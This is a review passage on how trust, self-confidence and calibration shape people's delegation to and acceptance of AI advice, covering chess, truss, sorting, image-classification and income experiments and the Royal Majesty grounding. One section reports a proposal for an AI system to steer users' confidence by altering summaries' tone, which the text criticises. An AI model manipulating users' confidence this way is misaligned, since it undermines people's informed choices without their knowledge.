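After each puzzle, participants rated how good they were at making chess moves and how good the AI was, each on a five-point scale, so self-confidence here means a belief about general ability. Whether people accepted a suggestion depended on their self-confidence, not on their confidence in the AI. Because participants gave ratings throughout, the researchers could relate each decision to the ratings given just before it, which was not possible in Patton's experiments. But they manipulated only the AI's accuracy, not self-confidence, so the experiment does not directly show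 that lowering someone's self-confidence makes them accept more advice.

### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistakes

Chong and colleagues also used the ratings to fit a model of how confidence changes with experience. In outline, each kind of confidence rises or falls from its previous level after every puzzle, depending on whether the experience was good or bad. People often blamed themselves for a failed suggestion and lost self-confidence, when they should have lost confidence in the AI. Since people with less self-confidence accepted more suggestions, a bad suggestion could make them more likely to accept later ones.

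The feedback made this mistake easy to make because it covered only the final move. Players who accepted a bad suggestion learned that the result was bad, but not whether their own first move would have been better, and those who rejected a suggestion never learned directly whether it was good.

Suppose a player's own moves are good 40% of the time and the assistant's suggestions only 20%. If every failure lowers self-confidence, and lower self-confidence leads the player to accept more suggestions, the cycle could sustain itself, because accepting more suggestions brings more failures. The player would do better alone but never sees a comparison that would show this.

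Some loss of self-confidence may be justified, however, because participants made the final decision themselves. A strong player should recognise a bad move when a computer suggests it, so accepting one is evidence that the player, as well as the assistant, is weak at chess.

How much trust changes after an aid succeeds or fails also depends on whether the person answered correctly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle gave 75 people 40 memory trials. Participants picked out a picture they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an aid, answered again and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. Trust fell more after a failure when the person's final answer was wrong, and rose more after a success when their first answer had been wrong.

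### The same experiment with trusses

The chess researchers ran a similar experiment in engineering design, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises alongside the chess results. Participants tried to improve the strength-to-weight ratio of a truss, a framework of bars like those in many bridges. This time both kinds of confidence predicted acceptance. People accepted more suggestions when they had more confidence in the AI and fewer when they had more confidence in themselves, which fits the rule from the delegation studies.

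The truss results also weaken the case for a vicious cycle. Self-confidence did not at first depend on the AI's accuracy, but it fell when the accuracy changed, whether the AI got worse or better. Self-blame for a poor AI's errors cannot explain a fall after the AI improves. Self-blame may have made people more likely to accept bad advice in the chess puzzles, but there is little evidence that this happens in other tasks.

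### Sorting products with an automated aid

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, reported that trust mattered and self-confidence did not. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, judging whether products were faulty from the length of vertical bars in pictures. Half of the products were faulty. One second after each picture appeared, an aid displayed a red "Sort out" cue or a green "Pass" cue.

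Half of the students worked with an aid that was better than they were at telling faulty products from intact ones, and the other half with one that was worse. Wiczorek and Meyer measured this ability as *sensitivity* (d′), which does not depend on any bias towards one answer. Guessing gives a sensitivity of 0. Working alone, the students averaged 1.79, or about 81% correct for someone without such a bias. The better aid had a sensitivity of 2.6, or 90% correct, and the worse aid 1.05, or 70%.

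The students first worked alone for 60 trials and rated their confidence in those decisions. They then practised with the aid for 80 trials, rated their trust in it, and used it for another 200. Trust after practice predicted how strongly people followed the green cue (r = .31), which the study calls "reliance" in the narrow human-factors sense. Trust did not predict how strongly they followed the red cue, and self-confidence predicted neither.

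The correlation with trust may partly reflect which aid students had, because it combines users of both aids, and students with the better aid both trusted it more and followed it more. The experiment did not vary self-confidence in a comparable way, since everyone did the same task alone beforehand. But aid quality can't fully explain the correlation with trust, because students with the better aid also followed red cues more, yet trust did not predict that behaviour.

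#### Using a good aid too little and a bad one too much

In the main trials, half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right. The table compares the sensitivity of people and aids, alone and together.

| | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, with feedback | Together, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 2.6 | 1.79 | 2.48 | 2.00 |
| Worse aid | 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.61 | 1.60 |

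Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do reliably better than students working alone, and they did much worse than the 2.6 they could have reached by always following the aid. Students with the worse aid gave it enough weight to make themselves less accurate than if they had ignored it, and feedback did not help them.

The difference between trust and self-confidence does not explain this pattern well. On five-point scales, students rated their confidence in themselves at 3.48 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, although the aid was clearly more accurate, which could explain why they used it too little. But they rated their trust in the worse aid at only 2.53 and still used it. Feedback also made people follow both aids more without raising their trust, so something besides trust affected their behaviour.

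Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people who receive an aid see themselves as part of a team, and feel they should contribute even when the aid is better and give it some say even when it is worse. The researchers compare this with a 1997 study by Harvey and Fischer, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice from novices, perhaps because rejecting all of it seemed wrong. Even the novices took no more than 40% of the advice offered to them.

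The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not vary who was responsible for the decision. People may instead combine two opinions by habit, without thinking of it as teamwork. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, most people averaged their estimates with the machine's, which also gives a good aid too little weight and a bad one too much. Combining opinions is not always a mistake. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend that people and aids work as a team when they use different information or methods, because each can then catch some of the other's errors.

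### Beliefs about the AI before its answer appears

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, reports the largest of the three experiments, with 240 people and 7,200 decisions. Participants had to choose whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a recommendation they have read. The abstract makes this sound like advice because it describes the choice as one between accepting the AI's output and acting independently.

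Participants checked grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about images, with ten trials of each. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images so that people could easily tell the levels apart. These figures are not estimates of what current models can do. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own answer if they had given one. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability to do the task.

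The main analysis of both ratings uses logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of a choice:

log-odds of delegating = 1.92 × belief in AI accuracy − 1.54 × self-confidence + adjustments for task and trial

Biswas and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient gives the effect of moving across the entire scale. A ten-point difference is more realistic. Ten more points of belief in the AI multiply the odds of delegating by 1.21, and ten more points of self-confidence multiply them by 0.86. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate about 55% of the time with the stronger belief, or 46% with the greater self-confidence. If both ratings rose by ten points, the rate would be 51%, because the two effects almost cancel out.

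That is roughly what we'd expect if people weighed trust against self-confidence. The coefficient for belief is larger, but the difference is small compared with the standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that both ratings matter and only weak evidence that belief matters more.

#### Conflicting summaries of the effect of self-confidence

The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence affected delegation. The introduction says self-confidence did not predict delegation once the analysis controlled for beliefs about the AI, but the abstract and results section say it reduced delegation even with that control. The summary of hypotheses describes the effect as robust only with the control, but the effect was also statistically significant without it (−1.12 or −1.08, depending on the method).

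The regression results contradict the statement in the introduction. Self-confidence had a clear effect on its own and a larger one after the adjustment. The effect was unclear only on the first trial of each task, before participants had any experience of the task. The estimate for that trial (−0.23, standard error 0.62) is too imprecise to show that self-confidence was irrelevant.

#### Where the beliefs came from

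Participants changed their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, prescribes. Before each task, they said what they would believe after one more right answer from the AI and after one more wrong one, and the researchers used these responses to work out how far each belief should move. For example, suppose someone puts the AI's chance of being right at 60%, and that belief carries the weight of nine earlier answers. One more correct answer should raise it by (100 − 60) / 10, or 4 points, but a change half that size would raise it by only 2.

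Participants also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a belief ten points higher began the next one about three points higher. Some of this link may exist because some people rate AI highly in every task, since it disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves. But the order of tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy in one task also affected beliefs at the start of the next. The researchers' estimate implies that participants would start a task with a belief about five points higher if the AI had been 90% accurate in the previous task than if it had been 30% accurate. Someone may therefore delegate a travel plan partly because the AI was good at describing pictures.

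### Explaining the disagreement

| | Chess | Product sorting | Grammar, travel and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw before the final choice | The AI's move, after choosing their own | The aid's cue | Nothing from the AI on that trial |
| Self-confidence rating | General ability, after each puzzle | Decisions in the block without the aid | Ability at the task, before it and after each trial |
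| AI accuracy | 80% or 20% | 90% or 70% | 30%, 60% or 90% |
| Feedback | On the final move | On the decision, for half of the people | The correct answer and the AI's answer |
| What predicted use | Self-confidence | Trust, for green cues only | Both |

None of the studies asked people how sure they were of a particular answer, so the studies do not disagree because some measured confidence in general ability and others confidence in a single answer. This may also be why the ratings did not predict behaviour better. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner’s identity can tell about change* describes an experiment that did ask about single answers. People judged which of two displays of moving dots was closer to vertical, rated their confidence, and then saw the answer of a human or machine partner. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they would change their minds than the difficulty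 of the trial or the accuracy of their first answer.

Answering before seeing advice could make self-confidence more important, because people must then decide whether to give up their own answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had answered first felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they switched to right advice. This fits the chess result. But truss designers also answered first, and their confidence in the AI still affected what they accepted.

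The truss experiment also suggests that feedback and the AI's accuracy are not complete explanations. It used the same accuracy levels as the chess experiment and gave feedback only on the final action (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022, *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*). Feedback could still explain part of the difference between the chess study and the study by Biswas and colleagues, whose participants had more evidence about the AI because they saw whether it was right even when they had answered for themselves.

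The AI's accuracy seems to affect how much either attitude matters. In the first 20 truss problems, designers with more self-confidence accepted fewer suggestions from the AI that was right 20% of the time, at most of the points when self-confidence was measured. With the AI that was right 80% of the time, self-confidence was unrelated to overall acceptance. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, belief in the AI affected delegation most in grammar, where the AI was worst, and least in image questions, where it was best. When a system is usually right, people may use it regardless of their self-confidence. But grammar always came with the least accurate AI, so the task could have caused the difference.

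A more convincing explanation is that the studies made different comparisons. The chess researchers tested whether self-confidence just before a decision predicted that decision. Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether people who were more confident before using the aid followed it less over the next 200 trials. The truss data show that the two results can differ. Self-confidence predicted individual decisions to accept suggestions, but more self-confident designers did not accept fewer suggestions overall when the AI was good.

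Wiczorek and Meyer's result therefore does not contradict the chess result. Their study may also have missed a small effect, since a correlation weaker than about .22 would not be statistically significant with 80 people. Together, the experiments suggest that both self-confidence and confidence in the AI can affect whether people use its answer. The claim that confidence in the AI plays no part is based on the chess puzzles, and the same group's truss experiment did not support it.

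Some studies combine trust and self-confidence into a single score. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* used simulated face-recognition software and subtracted people's self-confidence from their trust in the software. People with higher scores gained more accuracy from its advice. Such a score can help with prediction, but it can't show whether trust, self-confidence or both produced the benefit.

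### When the aid gets better or worse

Trust and self-confidence can guide people well only if they change when a system's performance changes. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues examined this in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2024). In two experiments, people identified the main colour in a series of pictures while an automated aid recommended an answer. The aid's reliability changed over 300 trials. In the first experiment, it rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell for the other.

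Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, summarise earlier studies of this kind, in which participants received no feedback. In those studies, the aid's initial reliability had a lasting effect on trust, and trust sometimes declined even though people kept relying on the aid. Without feedback, participants could not easily tell whether they or the aid had been right. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 139 people did a similar task and answered before and after seeing the recommendation. Their trust and self-confidence did not differ between rising and falling reliability, or between stages of the experiment.

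Holland and Neyedli then added feedback by telling participants the correct answer after each trial. Eighty people recruited online judged whether pictures contained more orange or more blue, with a true split of 51 to 49. The advice's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points every 50 trials. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

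Even with feedback, participants' ratings of trust and self-confidence did not follow the changes in the aid's reliability. People whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout than the other group did, even after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Self-confidence was similar in both groups and stayed level. Participants' accuracy, however, rose and fell with the aid's, which suggests that they kept following it. This link was stronger in the group whose aid was getting worse. Some participants may have repeated their ratings out of habit, since they answered the same two questions 30 times.

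## Calibration: knowing when to hand over and when to overrule

People who are less sure of themselves tend to delegate more and accept more advice, but this helps only if they are less sure about the cases they would get wrong. Someone can judge their overall accuracy correctly and still not know which of their answers are wrong. People therefore need metaknowledge as well as good calibration to decide which cases to hand over and when to overrule a system that disagrees with them.

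### Deriving the delegation rule

To get the most cases right, people should compare their own chance of being right on each case with the system's. But delegators seldom know the system's chance on a particular case. If they know only its overall accuracy, they can use that instead:

keep the case if P(person is right on this case) > system's overall accuracy; otherwise delegate it

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, use a simpler version: do the cases you are certain about and delegate the rest. This works perfectly for someone who always knows whether they are right. All the cases they keep are correct, and they would have got the others wrong anyway, so handing those over can't lower the score, however poor the system is:

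joint accuracy = person's accuracy + share of cases that only the system gets right

The rule is no use to someone whose certainty has nothing to do with being right. The cases they hand over are in effect a random sample. If d is the share they delegate:

joint accuracy = (1 − d) × person's accuracy + d × system's accuracy

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. A person who is less accurate than the system needs metaknowledge to do better than the system alone.

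### People and an image classifier

Fügener and colleagues tested how well people delegate in two main experiments with 902 participants. In the first, run in August 2018, 449 online workers each classified 100 images of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible labels. One group worked alone. Another could delegate images to an AI image classifier of that period, and knew its overall accuracy. They never saw the AI's answer, but they earned five cents if it was right, the same as for a right answer of their own.

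The researchers also worked out what would happen if the AI delegated to people. For each image, the classifier produces a score that estimates its chance of being right. When the score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, the researchers counted the person's answer instead of the AI's.

| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
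| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that delegated to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible combination | 89.9% |

The best possible combination of person and AI, which counts an image as correct if either got it right, is 18.2 points more accurate than people alone. An average person with perfect metaknowledge could have gained that much by delegating. The people who were allowed to delegate gained 2.3 points, which may have been chance, and they would have done better by handing over every image.

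Delegating raised the score ten points above what the AI achieved alone, and only three of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the joint score below that level. But these people had classified all 100 images, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. The joint score of 87.0% therefore shows how useful the AI's scores were for dividing the work. People who received only the images that were hard for the AI might have performed differently.

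People delegated sensibly when images were easy. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people classified correctly on their own, the delegation rate was about five percentage points lower for every ten-point increase in accuracy. Among the 41 harder images, the delegation rate was unrelated to difficulty, so people were about as likely to keep an image that hardly anyone could classify as one that most people could.

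### Teaching people the rule

This may have happened because people hadn't thought of a good rule, disliked using the AI, or didn't know which images they were getting wrong. To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate any image they rated below 4. For a third group, the computer applied that rule automatically.

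In the group that delegated freely, people's accuracy on the images they kept rose with their certainty:

| Certainty | Person's accuracy | Expected gain from delegating to an AI that is 77% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 34 points |
| 2 | 52% | 25 points |
| 3 | 68% | 9 points |
| 4 | 87% | −10 points |

These figures support the rule, because the AI is more accurate on average than the person at every level except 4. They also show that people had some metaknowledge.

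Both groups that used the rule delegated about 34% of images, compared with 13% in the group left to itself. If people were right on 87% of the images they kept and the AI on 77% of those it received, they should have scored

0.66 × 87% + 0.34 × 77% = 83.6%

The group with the advice scored 76.7% and the group with the automatic rule 77.5%, compared with 74.8% for those who delegated freely. Only the difference between the automatic rule and free delegation was statistically significant, and only just. Neither the advice group nor the rule group did reliably better than the AI alone, so both could have got about the same result by delegating every image.

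The calculation may be too optimistic for two reasons. The AI's 77% is an average over all images, and the AI may be less accurate on those that people find hard. People's most certain answers may also have been less accurate under the rule than the 87% without it. When delegation was automatic, people reported higher certainty regardless of how hard the images were. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some people rated their certainty 4 to stop the computer from delegating the image.

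Even a score of 83.6% would have been six points below the ceiling. At the highest level of certainty, 13% of answers are wrong, and under the rule people keep all of them, including some that the AI would have got right. At level 3, people are right 68% of the time, and delegating loses a right answer whenever the AI gets one of those images wrong. Avoiding both losses takes better metaknowledge, because four levels of certainty can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a level.

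People could tell easy images from harder ones, but their certainty was almost no guide to how difficult the harder ones were. According to the fitted line for the group that delegated freely, average certainty was about 2.8 for images that 20% of people could classify and about 2.9 for images that 60% could classify. On easier images, it rose from about 3.0 at 75% accuracy to 3.7 at 95%.

### Was it dislike of algorithms?

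*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after seeing them make the same mistakes. Fügener and colleagues reject it as the cause of the poor delegation. People delegated more often when they felt less certain, as someone willing to use the AI would. Those who received the advice more than doubled their delegation rate, and applying the rule automatically did not reliably work better than explaining it. People seemed to apply a sensible rule to faulty judgments of their own answers.

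This is good evidence against a general refusal to use the AI, but it doesn't rule out some reluctance. People without the rule delegated only 13% of images, although people with it were less than certain about roughly a third. If some people exaggerated their certainty to keep images from the AI, they were also showing reluctance.

A later experiment strengthens this doubt. In February 2021, 289 people did the same task, and half of them saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every image. The feedback didn't change how much they delegated (about 12% in both groups) or how well their certainty matched the difficulty of hard images. The groups scored 53.4% and 54.4%, and would have gained more than 20 points by delegating everything to the AI. Half of the people in each group delegated no more than about one image in 100. The researchers attribute the low accuracy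 to careless work by online participants during the pandemic, and careless people may also have ignored the option to delegate. Poor metaknowledge alone can't explain why people hardly used the AI when they could see it was much better than they were.

The AI's advantage as a delegator also held when the task was harder. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the images, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone were 48% accurate. Letting the AI delegate whenever its score was below 50% would still have raised joint accuracy to about 63%.

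### Information that improves delegation

If people can't judge their own answers well, a designer can give them more information about the task and the system. In *Enhancing AI Use*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues tested two kinds of information about the AI: how certain it was, shown before people chose whether to delegate, and whether it had been right, shown afterwards. Showing only one of these either had no effect on joint accuracy or reduced it. Showing both led people to delegate more often and to choose better cases to delegate, because they could check the expectation set by the AI's certainty against the outcome. *Enhancing AI Use* describes the combination as reducing unwarranted algorithm aversion, which suggests that people in that experiment were somewhat reluctant to use the AI.

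In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) gave people background information instead. Their 240 participants saw the age, education, occupation and working hours of 12 Americans and had to judge whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Some could look up how income varied with each attribute. Others could look up how accurate the AI was for people with different attributes. A third group could look up both, and a control group could look up neither.

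Participants first decided which of the 12 cases to delegate, then classified all 12 themselves, including the delegated ones. The researchers therefore had each participant's own answer to every delegated case, which most delegation experiments lack.

| Information available | Change in joint accuracy compared with none |
|---|---|
| How income varies | +1.7 points |
| Where the AI is accurate | +2.5 points |
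| Both | +7.2 points |

Only having both kinds of information produced a statistically reliable gain, and it was also reliably better than having either kind alone. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so they could have improved simply by delegating more. But people who knew only where the AI was accurate delegated the most cases and gained little. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that people with both kinds of information were better at choosing which cases to delegate. Some of the gain may also have come from better answers on the cases they kept, since knowing how income varies with occupation makes the task itself easier.

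Information about income alone made people feel better suited to the task, and they delegated about 1.8 fewer cases than people who had only information about the AI. In a statistical model that controlled for other ratings, joint accuracy was lower on cases where people rated themselves as better suited. This result conflicts with the paper's discussion, which describes greater self-confidence as helpful. Extra knowledge of a task may therefore make people keep cases that a more accurate system should handle.

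Before each choice about whether to delegate, participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to that case. These ratings strongly predicted delegation. Each ten-point increase in self-confidence multiplied the odds of delegating by about 0.38, and each ten-point increase in confidence in the AI multiplied them by about 2.2. Rating both parties just before choosing may have prompted people to compare them, which would make the link between confidence and delegation look stronger than it usually is.

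People who saw where the AI was accurate reported a higher mental load than the control group, whether or not they also had the information about income. They could cope with only 12 cases and four attributes, but a busy office might need a simpler summary.

### Confidence and correctness when people receive advice

Someone taking advice has to decide whether to keep their own answer when the system gives a different one. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, sort people's first answers by whether the person was confident and whether the answer was right. If there are only two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right.

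| First answer | Confidence | What is likely to happen when the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | The person keeps a right answer |
| Right | Low | The person gives up a right answer |
| Wrong | High | The person rejects a correction |
| Wrong | Low | The person accepts a correction |

Confidence is a good guide in the top and bottom rows and misleading in the middle two. A general lack of confidence makes people accept more corrections but also give up more right answers, and general overconfidence does the reverse. People improve on both only if they are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

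Ma and colleagues had 94 participants predict whether people earned more than $50,000, state their confidence, see an AI's prediction and then answer again. When participants' first answer differed from the AI's, they made more final errors if their confidence hadn't matched the correctness of that first answer.

The researchers also calculated each person's *expected calibration error*. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to the number of answers:

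calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and 0, so the calibration error is their average, 10 points. People with larger calibration errors had higher rates of both underreliance (ρ = .40) and overreliance (ρ = .34). However, the study counted every wrong final answer as underreliance if the AI had been right and as overreliance if it had been wrong. People who were bad at the task would therefore make more of these errors whatever their confidence.

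### Ways of calibrating self-confidence

In a second experiment, 241 people did the income task without an AI. Ma and colleagues compared a control group with groups using three methods:

- *Think* asked people which details favoured the opposite answer and why their own might be wrong, before they stated their confidence.
- *Bet* invited them to stake up to ten coins on each answer. The coins had a small cash value.
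- *Feedback* gave them 20 practice cases with the correct answers, told them when they had been over- or underconfident, and charted their confidence against their accuracy.

All three groups were more accurate than the control group, but only Think and Feedback improved calibration. Think was also more mentally demanding. People in the control group rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the Think and Feedback groups rated theirs, although it was actually less appropriate. People may therefore not notice that they need this training.

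The third experiment used Feedback with 117 people, about half of whom received the training before working with an AI that was 75% accurate. Training improved their calibration, reduced underreliance and raised their accuracy, but did not reliably reduce overreliance.

It is doubtful how much of this came from using the advice better. The trained group was already more accurate before seeing the advice, at 78%, and its final answers were not reliably better than its first ones. When people disagreed with the AI, training did not reliably change how often they switched or how often they ended up right. More accurate first answers alone would reduce underreliance as the study measured it. The feedback also gave people 20 extra practice cases with answers, so they may have learned more about incomes as well as about their own confidence. A comparison group with the same practice but no information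 about its calibration would have separated the two effects.

The clearest effect of training on how people used advice was that, when they and the AI disagreed, they more often sided with whichever was more confident. This is close to the delegation rule, except that people can use the AI's confidence in the particular case instead of its overall accuracy.

It works on average but not every time. The AI had high confidence in ten of the 20 cases and got nine of them right. It had low confidence in the other ten and got six right. Although well calibrated, its confidence was therefore misleading in seven cases: the one high-confidence case it got wrong and the six low-confidence cases it got right. In such cases, people with training made more errors than people without it. To do better, they would need some other sign of when the AI is wrong, such as knowledge of the kinds of cases it tends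 to get wrong.

### Raising or lowering confidence on purpose

Calibration tries to match people's confidence to their performance. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes pushing confidence towards a chosen level. This means lowering people's confidence when they are about to reject good advice and raising it when they are about to accept bad advice.

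In one study, 121 participants each read short summaries of 20 companies' earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and answered again. When their first prediction differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 42% of the time if their confidence had been low and 23% if it had been high.

| AI's prediction | Accepted with high confidence | Accepted with low confidence |
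|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

From these figures, Takayanagi and colleagues calculate that lowering confidence would increase the acceptance of right advice by 47.6%, and that raising it would reduce the acceptance of wrong advice by 51.6%. They describe this as improving team performance by nearly 50%, but the percentages are relative changes in how often people accept advice they disagree with. The absolute changes are 13 and 22 percentage points.

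The researchers also did not test whether changing someone's confidence changes which advice they accept. They compared decisions in which people felt confident with decisions in which they did not, and those decisions may have differed in other ways. The calculation also assumes that someone can control confidence perfectly and knows when to raise or lower it. If a system could detect whether its advice was right, it could correct the advice instead of adjusting the person's confidence.

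A more realistic use is to raise everyone's confidence when people are generally better than the AI. In the paper's hypothetical market shock, experts are right 65% of the time and an AI 55%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in about 48% of cases, and the expert is right in about 60 of every 100 disagreements. At the acceptance rates in the table, experts with low confidence would end up right in about 51 of those 100 disagreements, and experts with high confidence in about 59. Across all cases, high confidence would raise accuracy by about four percentage points. Experts would reject more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice.

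Takayanagi and colleagues suggest changing people's confidence by making the tone of the summaries more positive or negative without changing the facts. People were more confident after reading a positive or negative version of a summary than a neutral one. The link between the strength of the tone and confidence was weak (r = .22). Simple models could predict whether someone's confidence would be high or low with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the system would often intervene in the wrong cases.

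Changing a summary's tone to make an investor more confident also raises an ethical objection. The investor feels surer without having learned anything new, and may not know that the system chose the tone for that purpose. The tone could even change which way they expect the price to move. Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern about interfaces that steer people's choices, and argue that calibrating self-confidence respects users' autonomy. Their feedback gives people true information about their past answers, which they can examine or ignore. Every summary has a tone that will affect confidence, which is a reason to choose one that represents the evidence fairly, but doesn't justify changing the tone to steer the reader's decision.

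### Can one kind of training serve both arrangements?

Delegating and taking advice both require people to know when they are likely to be wrong, so better metaknowledge should help with both. But Ma and colleagues trained people to judge answers they had already given, while someone who delegates to save work has to judge a case before working on it. Being good at the first kind of judgment may not make a person good at the second. Delegators also need to know in advance where the system is reliable, whereas people who receive advice can examine its answer and any explanation.

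*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study that compares the same people delegating to AI and taking its advice. In 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents built on language models. In one phase, an AI teammate could answer questions by itself unless its team muted it for the rest of the game. In the other, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer.

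Teams were fairly good at muting their AI teammates. Eight of nine scored more points than they would have by leaving them on, and together they achieved 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, after an AI teammate might already have lost points. When teams received suggestions, the more common error was rejecting good ones. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from the AI and let it mislead them in 1.7%. When one AI teammate agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

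The same players seem to have relied on the AI too long when delegating and too little when taking advice. If so, a lesson that only raised their trust could improve their use of advice but make their delegation worse. The evidence on delegation is less reliable, however. Gor and colleagues also report that players muted the AI 3.4 questions too early on average. That can't be true of the same decisions if 73% came late and the 18% that came early were early by an average of 9.8 questions. Muting an AI for a whole game also differs from delegating one question at a time.

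None of these experiments trained people to delegate and then tested them on taking advice, or the reverse. Practice without an AI may not prepare people to work with one. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who had chosen to ask for the AI's advice. A sensible course would teach both delegators and people who receive advice to recognise their own likely errors. Delegators would then practise choosing which cases to hand over before they see any answer, and people who receive advice would practise resolving disagreements with the AI.

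## Overreliance: automation left unchecked and wrong advice accepted

Someone who delegates a task to the right system can still be harmed if the system later fails and nobody notices. This failure to monitor the system is called complacency, and it is the typical form of overreliance when people delegate tasks. When they take advice, the typical form is automation bias, which means following a recommendation without weighing the evidence.

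In their 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for relying on it too little. Lee and See attribute misuse to people unknowingly violating the assumptions behind the automation. They call the corresponding attitudes overtrust, when trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust, when trust falls short of them.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

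The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by these estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship off course.

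At about 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. It had sailed on unreliable positions for about 33.5 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See report. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had several ways to discover the fault:

- The GPS receiver displayed short codes showing that it had lost its satellite position. Officers read the coordinates from the same receiver every hour but did not notice the codes until after the grounding.
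- The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on a chart by hand. They took the positions from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map.
- An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, the two agreed and the alarm stayed silent.
- A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the officers did no deliberate cross-checking.
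- The depth alarm was at its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers checked the ship's position, but mostly against the source that had failed. The NTSB suggests that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, they may have believed they no longer needed a second source. They also knew little about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, the second officer had learned the system from manuals and routine use, and had probably had little practice in recognising a malfunction. The official cause includes poor training and poor equipment design as well as the officers' overreliance.

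### Why people stop checking

Checking automation takes attention that people could give to other work. Patton describes two studies in which people spent less time looking at an automated task as their workload rose. Trust did not change with workload in one study and fell in the other. People can therefore watch a system less because they are busier, even if they don't trust it more.

Reliable automation makes the problem worse because almost every check finds nothing wrong. Patton cites an experiment in which people looked at an automated task more often when the alerting system tended to miss events. They were responding to failures they had experienced, and someone whose system has never failed has no such experience to prompt checking.

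In a hypothetical example, two machines each run for 1,000 hours. The first fails 100 times, and its operator, who has learned to watch it, catches 90 of the failures. The second fails ten times, and its operator, who has rarely seen it fail, catches three. The second machine fails a tenth as often, but missed failures fall only from ten to seven.

People can sensibly check a reliable machine less often, since watching it constantly would cancel much of the benefit of delegating. They become complacent when they check less than the likelihood and severity of a failure justify. A study that records only where people look can't show that they are complacent.

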